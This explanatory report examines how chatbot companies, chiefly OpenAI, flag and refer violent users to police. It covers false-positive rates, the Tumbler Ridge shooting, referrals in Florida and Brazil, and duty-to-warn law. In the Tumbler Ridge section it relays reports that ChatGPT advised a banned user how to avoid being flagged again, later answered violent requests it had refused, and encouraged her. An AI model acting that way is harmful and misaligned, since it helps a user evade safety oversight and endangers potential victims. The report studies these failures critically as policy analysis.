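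If a monitoring system had the best model's false-positive rate of 3 per cent, it would wrongly flag 36 million of the 1.2 billion users each week, 30 times as many as in the example. The error rate in ordinary use should be lower, because the researchers chose conversations that were hard to judge, and most chats are about homework, recipes or work. But a user has many conversations in a week, and each one is another chance to be wrongly flagged.

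*SITO* (2026) reports tests of a commercial tool that companies use to find harmful text. The researchers calculated that if 1 per cent of cases were harmful, between 18 and 36 per cent of the tool's flags would be right for bullying, social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information) and recruiting people to move stolen money. None of these categories is violence, but if one user in a million were planning violence, such users would be 10,000 times rarer than the harm assumed in this calculation.

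The tool produced no false positives in three other categories, each tested on 115 to 118 harmless English cases, but the researchers calculate that a false-positive rate of 3.2 per cent could have produced the same result. Showing that a system's rate is below 0.1 per cent, as in the example, would require testing about 3,000 harmless cases without a mistake.

*SITO* also found a higher false-positive rate on text originally written in Ukrainian (4.3 per cent) than on English text (1.3 per cent), although the difference may be due to the examples rather than the language. A rate measured in English may not hold everywhere a service is used.

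### What threat assessment says about warning signs

Psychologists, police officers and school staff were trying to identify potential attackers long before chatbots existed. In their field, behavioural threat assessment, they look at what a person is doing rather than whether he fits a profile. *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2012) lists eight kinds of behaviour that may show rising risk, including researching and preparing for an attack, a growing fixation on a person or cause, and signs that someone thinks violence is his last resort.

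Another is leakage, which means telling a third party about an intention to do harm. Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues (2002) studied 37 attacks on American schools for *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative*. In 81 per cent of them, at least one other person knew the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. Only 17 per cent of the attackers had threatened their targets directly, so looking only for direct threats would have missed most of them.

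Adults seem to leak their intent less often than minors. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 attackers and found leakage in 56 per cent of cases, including seven of the eight attackers under 18 but only about half of the adults.

Someone planning violence could tell a chatbot what they would have told a friend, and also ask it questions they would never ask a friend. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that cases involving chatbots are increasing. One, Andrea Ringrose in Vancouver, describes people who go to a chatbot to have their feelings confirmed and end up researching an attack, which she calls "facilitated fixation". These accounts come from confidential cases and don't include rates. It isn't known whether attackers confide in chatbots as often as they do in people.

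The larger problem is that studies of leakage start with attackers and look back. They estimate what share of attackers gave a warning, which is close to sensitivity, but not what share of people who give the same warnings go on to attack. Even if 81 per cent of school attackers told someone beforehand, nearly all teenagers who say such things will not attack a school.

Violence is hard to predict even when it is common and trained staff know the person. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour in 73 samples* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for nearly 25,000 people, mainly offenders and psychiatric patients. Of those rated as moderate or high risk for violence, 41 per cent later committed a violent offence. A chatbot company is looking for a much rarer event among people its staff have never met.

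Chatbot monitoring also draws on less information than a threat assessment team, which can interview the person, his family and his teachers, and find out whether he has a weapon or has just lost his job. Mother Jones notes that chatbot use gives only a partial picture, drawn from what someone types or says.

People fixated on violence often have no particular ideology, and their reasons vary so much that these people can be "extremely difficult to identify", according to Sir Adrian Fulford, who chairs the public inquiry into the 2024 attack on a children's dance class in Southport, England (LBC, *Young people ‘must be diverted from impulses that led to Southport attack’*). But he had already found that this attack could and should have been prevented, and that no organisation took responsibility for the risk the attacker posed, so better prediction might not have helped.

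### Ranking cases instead of predicting violence

Defenders of monitoring can accept all of this and still argue that the software only has to pick out the most worrying cases for people to read first, not predict an attack. On this view, a flag that is right one time in 1,000 is still useful, because the flagged user is about 1,000 times as likely as the average user to be planning an attack.

The reply is a good one, and OpenAI reports results from a similar approach in another field. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, it announced on 16 November 2026 a classifier for images of child sexual abuse that gives each image a risk score to help reviewers decide what to examine first. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in early internal tests, the classifier reduced the number of images needing review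 by 48 per cent while finding about as many abusive ones. However, a reviewer can tell from an image whether it shows abuse, whereas a chat about violence may not reveal what the user intends.

Ranking flags also takes staff to review them. If a first look takes five minutes, reading all 1.2 million flags in the example would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time. A team of 100 could read 48,000 flags a week, or 4 per cent. If they chose flags at random, they would find about 48 of the 1,188 planners the software had flagged.

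Suppose instead that the software ranks the flags well enough to put 80 per cent of those planners in the top 4 per cent. The same 100 reviewers would then read about 950 planners' cases. If they kept 90 per cent of these and cleared 99 per cent of the harmless ones, as before, about 855 planners and 470 other people would remain. About 65 per cent of the remaining cases would involve planners, compared with 8 per cent without ranking, and the team would be a twenty-fifth of the size needed to read every flag.

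With this ranking, the company would miss more planners, 345 instead of 131, because some would be too far down the list for anyone to read. It would also need software that could do the ranking. The company would already have used the obvious signs to choose the 1.2 million, so the software would have to find further differences between a planner and a novelist whose chats had also looked suspicious.

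Five minutes may also be too short. Mother Jones estimates that the Florida State University records would fill about ten books, mostly with ChatGPT's long replies. Reading them all would take about 53 hours, at 80,000 words a book and 250 words a minute. Reading only the user's side might take a day, and a model could summarise the rest, but the reviewer could then miss anything important that the summary left out.

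If each of the 1,325 cases left after the ranked review took a full day to investigate, the work would occupy another 265 people. They would need to know many languages, have some training in threat assessment, and work nights and weekends. On the morning of the Florida State University shooting, the man now charged spent nearly three hours asking ChatGPT about guns and mass shootings, and the attack began about three minutes after his last question. A reviewer who opened the case that afternoon would have been too late, however high it was ranked.

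## From a flagged conversation to a prevented attack

OpenAI's reviewers read a user's violent conversations about eight months before she attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. The company closed her account without telling the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge case in order

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, about a dozen employees debated whether to contact the police. Some urged the company to do so, but its leaders decided the case didn't meet the standard for a referral. OpenAI banned the account.

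On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, injured dozens of other people and shot herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, according to company and police statements reported in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

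The ban became public on 20 February, and Canadian ministers called OpenAI's executives to Ottawa the following week. In April, Sam Altman publicly apologised for not alerting the police, and victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits against the company. The New York Times (2026) reports that survivors filed another 30 around the start of September. Later in September, an American magazine published details of what the attacker had discussed with ChatGPT, including on a second account.

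### What OpenAI admits and what others claim

OpenAI confirms that the second account existed. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the automated system had detected the first account, and that people had then reviewed it for a rule violation and a possible referral but found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

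The letter contains nothing about what she wrote on that account. The details come from Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which cites three sources and material from her ChatGPT history. The magazine reports that she returned soon after the ban and told the chatbot about it. She said she had been banned over a scenario in which she attacked a real shopping mall, but claimed the scenario was made up. The chatbot then advised her on how to avoid another flag. Over the next eight months she kept bringing up weapons and mass killing. ChatGPT at first refused some of her requests but later answered them. She last used it on the day of the attack.

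These reports are detailed, but outsiders can't check them. paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), a Canadian Press report, notes that the magazine didn't disclose its sources and that OpenAI hadn't answered requests for comment. The RCMP said every company it had asked for data had complied, so investigators may be able to compare the published extracts with the originals. In November, Mother Jones published further conversations in which the chatbot reportedly encouraged the attacker and gave advice about gun-related equipment. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't immediately respond to those either.

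The plaintiffs go further than the press, alleging that OpenAI's leaders knew she was planning a mass attack and that ChatGPT deepened her fixation on violence and pushed her towards it. OpenAI denies the allegations. The staff debate shows that some employees thought she might be dangerous, but not that the leaders believed she had a plan. Whether they did depends on what the June conversations contained and how the people in the debate interpreted them, and a court may eventually examine both.

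If the reports about the second account are accurate, OpenAI missed two chances to find it. Its system for repeat offenders could have recognised the person, or its ordinary monitoring could have flagged the new conversations regardless of who wrote them. O'Leary's letter acknowledges that the system failed to recognise her. OpenAI hasn't explained why its reviewers didn't find the account during eight months of new conversations about violence.

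### Why early planning falls below the threshold

For OpenAI to refer the first account to the police, the account's activity had to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). In ordinary language, a risk is credible if there is good reason to think the person means to cause harm and could do it, and imminent if the harm is likely to come soon. A prisoner who writes that he will shoot his brother tonight has named an imminent date, but his threat isn't credible while he is locked up. Someone saving money for a gun to use next year may be a credible danger but not an imminent one.

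Early planning tends to fail the test of imminence. Even if the June conversations expressed a sincere wish to kill, few people would call an attack eight months away imminent. Evidence that a threat is credible also often comes late, because people may settle on a target, a weapon and a date only as a plan develops. Until then, a reviewer has little evidence to distinguish them from someone who is venting anger or writing a story.

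Banning a user can make a threat harder to assess, because it cuts off messages that might have supplied missing details. A company that bans users early but refers them to the police only when an attack is close has to decide whether to refer them while it still knows very little.

A rule that requires every detail of a plan before a user is referred can exclude most of the people a company wants to find. Suppose that, among people planning an attack, 60 per cent tell the chatbot their target, 50 per cent their means and 30 per cent their timing, and that telling it one makes them no more or less likely to tell it another. Only 9 per cent would meet a rule requiring all three, while 45 per cent would meet a rule requiring at least two. These percentages are invented, and OpenAI hasn't described its old criteria as a checklist.

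The looser rule would also lead to more referrals of people who mean no harm. A novelist whose villain has a target, a weapon and a date might meet even the strict version. OpenAI argued in February that referring too many people can cause distress, for instance when officers arrive unannounced at a user's home, and that it raises privacy concerns.

### How OpenAI loosened the threshold

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had changed its criteria. She wrote that the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months earlier, and that the criteria now allowed for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. OpenAI repeated this in its April statement on community safety. The threshold still contained the words "imminent and credible", but reviewers could now conclude from less explicit evidence that a user met it.

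O'Leary also wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the account, which it had only banned in June 2025. This is the company's most important admission about the case, but the people who reached that conclusion knew what had happened since. A fairer test would be to mix the June conversations with other flagged cases, remove identifying details, and give them all to trained reviewers who hadn't followed the news.

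Canada's AI Safety Institute, a government research body, may be able to do something similar. Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports that by April it had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. In March, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman to have the company reassess every message it had flagged in the past year to decide whether the RCMP should see it, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026).

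In her letter, O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks on how readily the automated system flags possible violence. These measures would address separate failures. A looser referral rule doesn't help if the software never flags the account, and direct police contacts are useful only if someone decides to refer a case.

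### Whether a referral would have changed anything

The police already knew the attacker. Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026) reports that officers had visited her several times over her mental health and had sometimes taken her into custody for assessment. They had also removed guns from the family home about two years before the attack, but the guns were returned after a successful court petition (Global News, 2026).

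This history may have made a referral more valuable. The police knew about the mental health crises and the guns, while OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios. She had also made a simulation on Roblox, a gaming platform, of a mass shooting at a mall. A referral in June 2025 would have given officers a reason to put these facts together. They could have spoken to the family, asked about guns in the house, sought a new assessment or warned the school. A report of violent scenarios might also have supported a new application under Canada's "red flag" laws, which allow the removal of guns over mental health concerns.

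The police had also already tried some of the strongest measures available to them, without lasting effect. They had detained her for assessment, after which she came home, and had taken the guns, which were returned through a court process. The RCMP also said it had never held the two guns believed to have been used in the killings. Global News reports that investigators didn't know where the main one had come from. If she acquired it after the summer of 2025, officers who searched the house that June would not have found it.

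An officer might also have read the conversations much as OpenAI's leaders did, seen a troubled teenager describing imaginary violence, and closed the file. But the police, unlike OpenAI, could visit her, talk to people who knew her and check what was in the house. So a referral could have been useful even without proof that she was dangerous.

Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Suppose a referral would have had a one in ten chance of stopping this attack. Since eight people died, it would have saved 0.8 lives on average, and almost anyone who knew that would make it. But in June 2025, OpenAI didn't know which of its cases would end in an attack. If one in 500 similar cases did, with the same death toll, each referral would save 0.0016 lives on average, or one life for every 625 referrals. Whether that justifies the referrals depends partly on how the police respond, because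 a careful conversation with a family does much less harm than sending armed officers to the door.

Several pieces of evidence would help decide between the two answers. The date on which she obtained the main gun would show whether the police could have found it in 2025. The court file on the petition would show why the other guns were returned and whether a warning about mass violence might have changed that decision. The full June conversations would show whether officers had grounds to act. The RCMP's usual response to similar warnings about people it already knows would also help, since it is a better guide to what the force would have done than anyone's promise after the event.

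On the public evidence, a referral would have given the police a real chance to intervene, but nobody can say how large. Her second account strengthens the case for a referral. If the reported conversations are genuine, a police inquiry lasting into the autumn could have led officers to ask OpenAI for newer records, and the company might then have found the account while she was still using it.

### Referrals that led to arrests

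In two cases from 2026, OpenAI did alert the authorities, and the police arrested someone before an attack.

A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI, and that federal agents gave his messages to the county sheriff's office in May. Infobae's *Condenan a hombre de Florida que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026), citing court documents, adds that he had described a murder-suicide plan and said he was tracking her schedule.

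The sheriff's deputies then found evidence outside the chatbot. The woman gave them screenshots of threatening messages, and they learned that he had kept contacting her from different numbers after she blocked him. They arrested him in May. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone. Under the plea deal he avoided prison and a felony conviction, but got eight years of probation. He must wear an electronic monitor for two years, accept mental health treatment, and stay away from his former girlfriend and from guns.

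In the Brazilian case, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT for two months about killing his young son and attacking other people. Police arrested him on 19 June, one day before the date he had chosen. OpenAI told Exame that it was the source of the alert (*Como a OpenAI decide quando avisar a polícia sobre conversas no ChatGPT*, 2026). The company had sent his messages to the FBI, which contacted a cybercrime unit in Brazil's justice ministry. That unit then contacted the state police.

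His messages were unusually explicit. ABC Color's *Cómo ChatGPT detectó el plan de un padre* (2026) quotes Álvaro Machado Dias, a professor at the Federal University of São Paulo, who noted that they specified a victim, a method, the means and an imminent date. Someone in the early stages of planning may not have decided most of these things, let alone typed them. The case therefore doesn't test the looser criteria. It does show that a referral can pass through several agencies in time when the threat is explicit, although the arrest came with only a day to spare.

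The man spent 54 days in custody. vb.kg's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*, citing the BBC, reports that he left custody on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation. LBCI's *عرضتُ 50 ألفاً ليقتله... محادثة مع ChatGPT تكشف والد حاول قتل طفله* reports that he faced no formal charges at that point, and that Brazilian law doesn't usually punish preparation alone.

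A teenager's case in Argentina also began with an alert from the FBI. The source of that alert was not public. It could have come from a chatbot company, but the FBI also receives tips from social networks, foreign police forces and members of the public. The case can't count as a success for chatbot monitoring unless the FBI or a company confirms that monitoring led to the alert.

In October 2026, OpenAI alerted the Brazilian authorities again, this time about conversations concerning a possible attack on the country's president. According to a federal police report cited in Correio do Brasil's *ChatGPT capta conversas sobre possível atentado contra o presidente* (2026), the company said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the conversations involved a "possible emergency" with a risk of death or serious injury. That sounds more tentative than "imminent and credible", though a notice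 to the police may be worded differently from the test that reviewers apply.

### Why an arrest doesn't prove prevention

The alert in Espírito Santo may well have averted a tragedy, as Exame concludes, but we can't tell from the arrest alone what the man would have done the next day.

His lawyer says he was writing nonsense to a chatbot and took no practical steps. Police found a rope and bottles of unidentified substances in his home, and were still examining these and his phone to see whether he had begun to prepare. He had told ChatGPT that he offered money to a hired killer, who refused because the intended victim was a child. If investigators found that person and confirmed the story, they would have far stronger evidence of a real plan than the messages provide.

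In the Florida case, the deadline the man had set in March passed weeks before the sheriff's office received his messages. His arrest in May therefore can't explain why he didn't kill the woman by that deadline, though he might still have attacked her later. A deputy who read the messages said they showed "rehearsal and planning", while the man's lawyer said he owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT he did. He admitted to stalking the woman, and she was already frightened. The referral helped to stop that harm, whether or not he would ever have killed her.

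In both countries, the police received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, so they were missing some evidence about how serious he was. A man who repeats a violent statement after the chatbot tries to calm him down may be more worrying than one who repeats it because the chatbot asked him to continue a story.

An arrest can also postpone an attack without preventing it. The Brazilian man was in custody on the date he had chosen, but he went home less than two months later. His safety and his son's then depended on the tag, the order to stay away and whatever help he received. The Florida man's probation lasts longer than his two days in jail and includes treatment, so it may do more to reduce the danger.

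Counting everyone who doesn't attack after a referral as a success overstates how well referrals work. If a company referred 200 people, ten of whom would otherwise commit an attack, and the police stopped six of the ten, 196 people would attack nobody. That looks like a 98 per cent success rate, but 190 of the 200, or 95 per cent, would have attacked nobody anyway. The referrals would have prevented six attacks, but nobody could tell from a list of the 196 which six people would have carried them out.

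To estimate the effect of referrals, researchers would need to know what happens to similar people whom nobody refers. OpenAI's files could provide a rough comparison. If the company reassessed a year of old flags, as Canada's minister asked, it would find people who fell below the old threshold but would meet the new, lower one. The police could then check how many had committed violence since being flagged. If almost none had, the lower threshold would probably prevent few attacks. A high number would suggest that the old threshold had missed many dangerous people.

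Researchers would have to treat this comparison carefully, because attacks are so rare that a year of flagged conversations might involve one attack or none. They could more easily count lesser signs of danger, such as illegally acquiring a gun, following a victim or assaulting someone. A referral that leads the police to a loaded gun and a written plan does not prove that an attack would have happened, but it is much better evidence than an arrest based only on messages.

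### Whether anyone noticed before the Florida State University shooting

In April 2025, a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and injured six. The local television station WCTV obtained the defendant's ChatGPT conversations from a state attorney's office. Besides sending the messages described earlier, he had asked what happens in court to people who attack schools, according to Mother Jones.

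The magazine's account mentions no flag, ban or referral before the attack. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, people at OpenAI read the conversations and argued about them. If nothing was flagged in Florida, changing the referral threshold could not have helped, because reviewers had no case to refer. If OpenAI's software flagged the account and nobody acted, the problem was in the review. Florida opened a criminal investigation into the company in April 2026, and its investigators could request the records that would show which happened.

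Some of his earlier conversations might have justified a closer look, and a reviewer who saw them weeks before the attack would have had time to act. He asked his last questions minutes before the attack, when a person would not have had time to respond. He already had the gun by then, and only automatically refusing to answer or ending the conversation could have been quick enough.

### What each action can stop

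A company that notices a dangerous user can end the chat, pause or ban the account, alert a parent, or make a referral, and each of these steps affects a different part of the danger.

| Action | What it can stop | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a chat | A conversation that is feeding a fixation or helping with a plan | The account, and the chance to start another chat |
| Pausing an account | Use of that account for a time | Other accounts, other chatbots and any weapon |
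| Banning an account | All further use of that account | Other accounts, other chatbots and any weapon |
| Alerting a parent | Access to a gun at home, or growing isolation, if the parent acts | The danger from adults and from teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's |
| Referral | Access to weapons or to the victim, if the police have grounds and time | The danger if the police find no grounds, can't identify the user or arrive too late |

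Ending a chat is the quickest response because it needs no human decision. It might interrupt someone who has spent hours working himself into a rage with a chatbot, but it won't stop him from carrying out a plan he has already finished or continuing the conversation on another service. A pause lasts longer and may give him time to calm down. Under OpenAI's new rule, several ended chats can lead to a pause. The rule would be more useful if it also alerted a reviewer, because a user who keeps bringing up violence after ChatGPT has ended the conversation has given the company new evidence.

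In Tumbler Ridge, the ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. If OpenAI had recognised her when she returned, she might have switched to a competitor, but the company would also have had another reason to reconsider a referral. Someone who goes back to the same subject after a ban is probably more worrying than someone who drops it. A system that detects banned users who return can therefore help to identify danger as well as enforce bans.

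Parents can do things a chatbot company can't, such as lock up a gun, look in a bedroom or take their child to a doctor. Constantin reports that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. According to CNA, the company also plans to tell them when it pauses an account because the teenager repeatedly discusses violence. These alerts came too late for Tumbler Ridge, since OpenAI had already banned the attacker's account when it introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025. A parent may also be unable to cope with what an alert reveals, or may be in danger, like the attacker's mother, who was among the first people killed.

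The existing alerts for self-harm suggest that the new ones may not arrive in time. In the tests described earlier, Common Sense Media found that the self-harm alerts came late or not at all. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports OpenAI's reply that accounts can take hours to link and that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none produced a timely alert. Neither side describes a test of alerts about violence.

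In April, OpenAI also said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the user might need support. This could help someone who is frightened by his own thoughts and wants a friend to know, but a person who has decided to attack others has little reason to name a contact.

Of all these actions, a referral has the best chance of separating a person from a weapon or a victim. It also does the most harm when the company is wrong, and it hands control to an agency that may do too much or too little. The actions work best together. A company can end the conversation immediately, have a reviewer read the account that day, and contact the police while its records are still current. After the referral, it can keep watching for new accounts and tell the police about any change.

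### More than 200 referrals, but no outcomes

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day, but didn't say how many led to a police visit, search, arrest or charge. The total also doesn't show how many users OpenAI banned for violence but chose not to refer, a group that would have included the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

The figure is far smaller than the number of reports OpenAI makes about child sexual exploitation. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 of those, or about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Software can match many abusive images to known ones, whereas a referral about violence usually depends on someone's judgement of what a user might do. With only about two violence referrals a day, OpenAI should be able to ask the police what happened in each case.

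Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that greater openness is a better response to Tumbler Ridge than simply reporting more people to the police. A company's referrals could rise because it is finding more dangerous people, because its reviewers have become more nervous, or because it has more users. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing what happened after the referrals.

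OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* (2026) reports that the first edition will cover the second half of 2026, and that new editions will follow every six months, all with data and anonymised examples. Readers would learn little from examples of arrests alone, because a company can choose the ones that went well. They would learn more from the time between the first flag and the referral, the share of users the police identified, the number of cases in which police found a weapon or other preparations, and the number in which they judged the person harmless.

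OpenAI may not have all of this information, because police often keep the details of investigations private and record results differently from country to country. It could still report how often it asked for an outcome and how often it received one. It could also count the attacks committed by people whose accounts it had flagged but not referred. To do that, it would have to check its records whenever police named an attacker, as it did after Tumbler Ridge.

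## Whether AI companies should have to warn the police

OpenAI decides which users to report to the police, and it can change its criteria at any time. No statute in the United States or Canada clearly required it to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025. Victims, governments and legislators now want the law to specify whether a company in that position must give a warning.

A legislature could require companies to report certain threats and fine those that don't. A court could instead find that a company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, and order it to compensate the victims. A statute sets the threshold for reporting in advance, whereas a jury in a negligence case already knows that people died when it decides what the company should have done.

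### The argument for a duty to warn

People who want a legal duty to warn rely on four premises: a chatbot company can see a serious threat, the burden of a warning is small compared with the loss of a life, the police can act on the warning, and companies have failed to warn when left to set their own rules.

The first premise is weak because attackers are so rare that most flags are wrong, and reviewers disagree about the difficult cases. A law that made companies report every possible threat would give the police the names of many harmless people, such as novelists writing about violence. Supporters can answer by limiting the duty to users whom a trained person has already judged dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's safety team recommended a referral and its leaders vetoed it.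 If that is true, the company needed a rule requiring it to act on its own staff's conclusion in that case, rather than better detection.

The more warnings concern users who would never attack, the more harm the warnings do for each life saved. In the earlier illustration, where one referred user in 500 would attack, 625 referrals saved one life. Suppose that one police visit in 10,000 ends in a death, perhaps because an officer shoots a confused man. Those 625 visits would cause about 0.06 deaths. But if the law lowers the threshold until only one referred user in 50,000 would attack, it takes 62,500 referrals to save one life, and about six people die as a result of the visits. Deaths caused equal lives saved when one referred user in 8,000 would attack. These figures are invented and leave out injury, fear and lost privacy, but they show how warnings can do more good than harm under a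 narrow duty and not under a broad one.

The police may also be unable to do much about a conversation that a company reports, as their earlier dealings with the Tumbler Ridge attacker suggest. Supporters of a duty to report can reply that officers still have more options than a company, but the duty doesn't give the police more staff. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues found in *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024) that American police received more reports of online child abuse than they could investigate, and struggled to tell which were urgent.

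One failure doesn't show how often voluntary rules fail. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for alerting the police, and it could do so again faster than a legislature could amend a statute. It could also tighten them, and outsiders would have no way to check. In the opinion article *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) argues that a private threshold prevents the public from telling whether a safety system works. He also opposes a blanket rule to report every disturbing conversation, because he thinks it would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police.

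The four premises therefore give much better support to a duty to report threats that a reviewer has found credible than to a duty to report anything suspicious.

### The therapist's duty in Tarasoff

The usual legal comparison is with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. According to the complaint, a patient told a psychologist at a university hospital in 1969 that he would kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, when she came home from abroad. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers held him briefly, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the patient killed her about two months later.

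People ordinarily have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The court made an exception for therapists because they have a special relationship with their patients. If a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, or should have determined this under the profession's standards, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

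The psychologist in the Tarasoff case had told the police, so he would have satisfied a law that required only a referral, and Tarasoff would still have died. A duty to protect requires more than a duty to report, but a chatbot company can do little to protect a potential victim beyond contacting that person or the police.

California later limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. Section 43.92 of the Civil Code now limits therapists' liability to serious threats against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A user who writes about shooting strangers in a crowd may not identify any victim, so a law based on the therapist's duty might not cover many of the mass attacks that prompted this debate.

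The Supreme Court of Canada took a broader view in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). It allowed a psychiatrist whom a defence lawyer had hired to examine a client to disclose what he had learned, but didn't require him to. The court looked for a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. It said a threat could be imminent if it created a sense of urgency, even if the person meant to act years later. On that reading, a plan for an attack eight months away could qualify.

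A therapist has met the patient, can ask questions and has years of professional training, whereas chatbot reviewers read text from people they will never meet. AI companies also have to judge far more people. If one person in 1,000 is wrongly judged to be dangerous, a therapist who treats 1,000 patients in a career makes that mistake once, while a company with 1.2 billion users makes it 1.2 million times. Courts can compare a therapist's decision with what other competent therapists would have done, but chatbot reviewers have no established professional standard.

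In other ways, a company is in a better position than a therapist. It has an exact record of everything the user typed, and its reviewers can reread months of messages. Its chatbot also takes part in the conversation. If the chatbot encourages a user's fixation, the company is helping to create the danger and can't claim to be a bystander. The comparison with Tarasoff is therefore strongest when a reviewer has read a long record and identified likely victims, and weakest when software has flagged a few messages.

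### What the law requires or permits

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when communications providers can disclose the contents of users' messages. Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may disclose the contents of messages to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. It also doesn't use the word "imminent", and in 2002 Congress removed the word "immediate" from an earlier version.

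Congress wrote the Act for services such as email and remote storage, so it is unclear how far it covers chatbot conversations. If it doesn't apply, it doesn't stop the company from reporting. The Act also defines government bodies as federal, state or local ones in the United States, so the exception doesn't clearly cover sending messages straight to a foreign police force. When OpenAI reported the Brazilian farmer, it did so through the FBI.

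Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires providers of hosting services to promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk. But Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor users, and the Act's introductory text adds that Article 18 provides no legal basis for profiling them to find possible crimes.

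Whether Article 18 covers chatbots depends on what counts as hosting, which the Digital Services Act defines as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps a user's messages in a chat history, which looks like hosting. But it also writes answers, and most people use it for those rather than to store their questions. OpenAI lists transparency reports under the Act for 2024 and 2025, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers some of its services, but this doesn't settle whether Article 18 applies to private chats.

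Canada's federal privacy law already lets companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. OpenAI's terms may also have allowed a referral to the police. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the privacy policy in force outside the United States and Europe in June 2025 let the company share data with authorities to protect the public.

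The main Canadian proposal since the attack is Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. GALA, a network of law firms, says a new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. The maximum penalty would be C$20 million or 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

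Guidance is weaker than a fixed duty to report, and it isn't entirely certain which chatbots the bill would cover. It would apply to systems that someone can use to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, finds that ChatGPT and Claude meet the other parts of the definition and that the relationship requirement is the least certain part.

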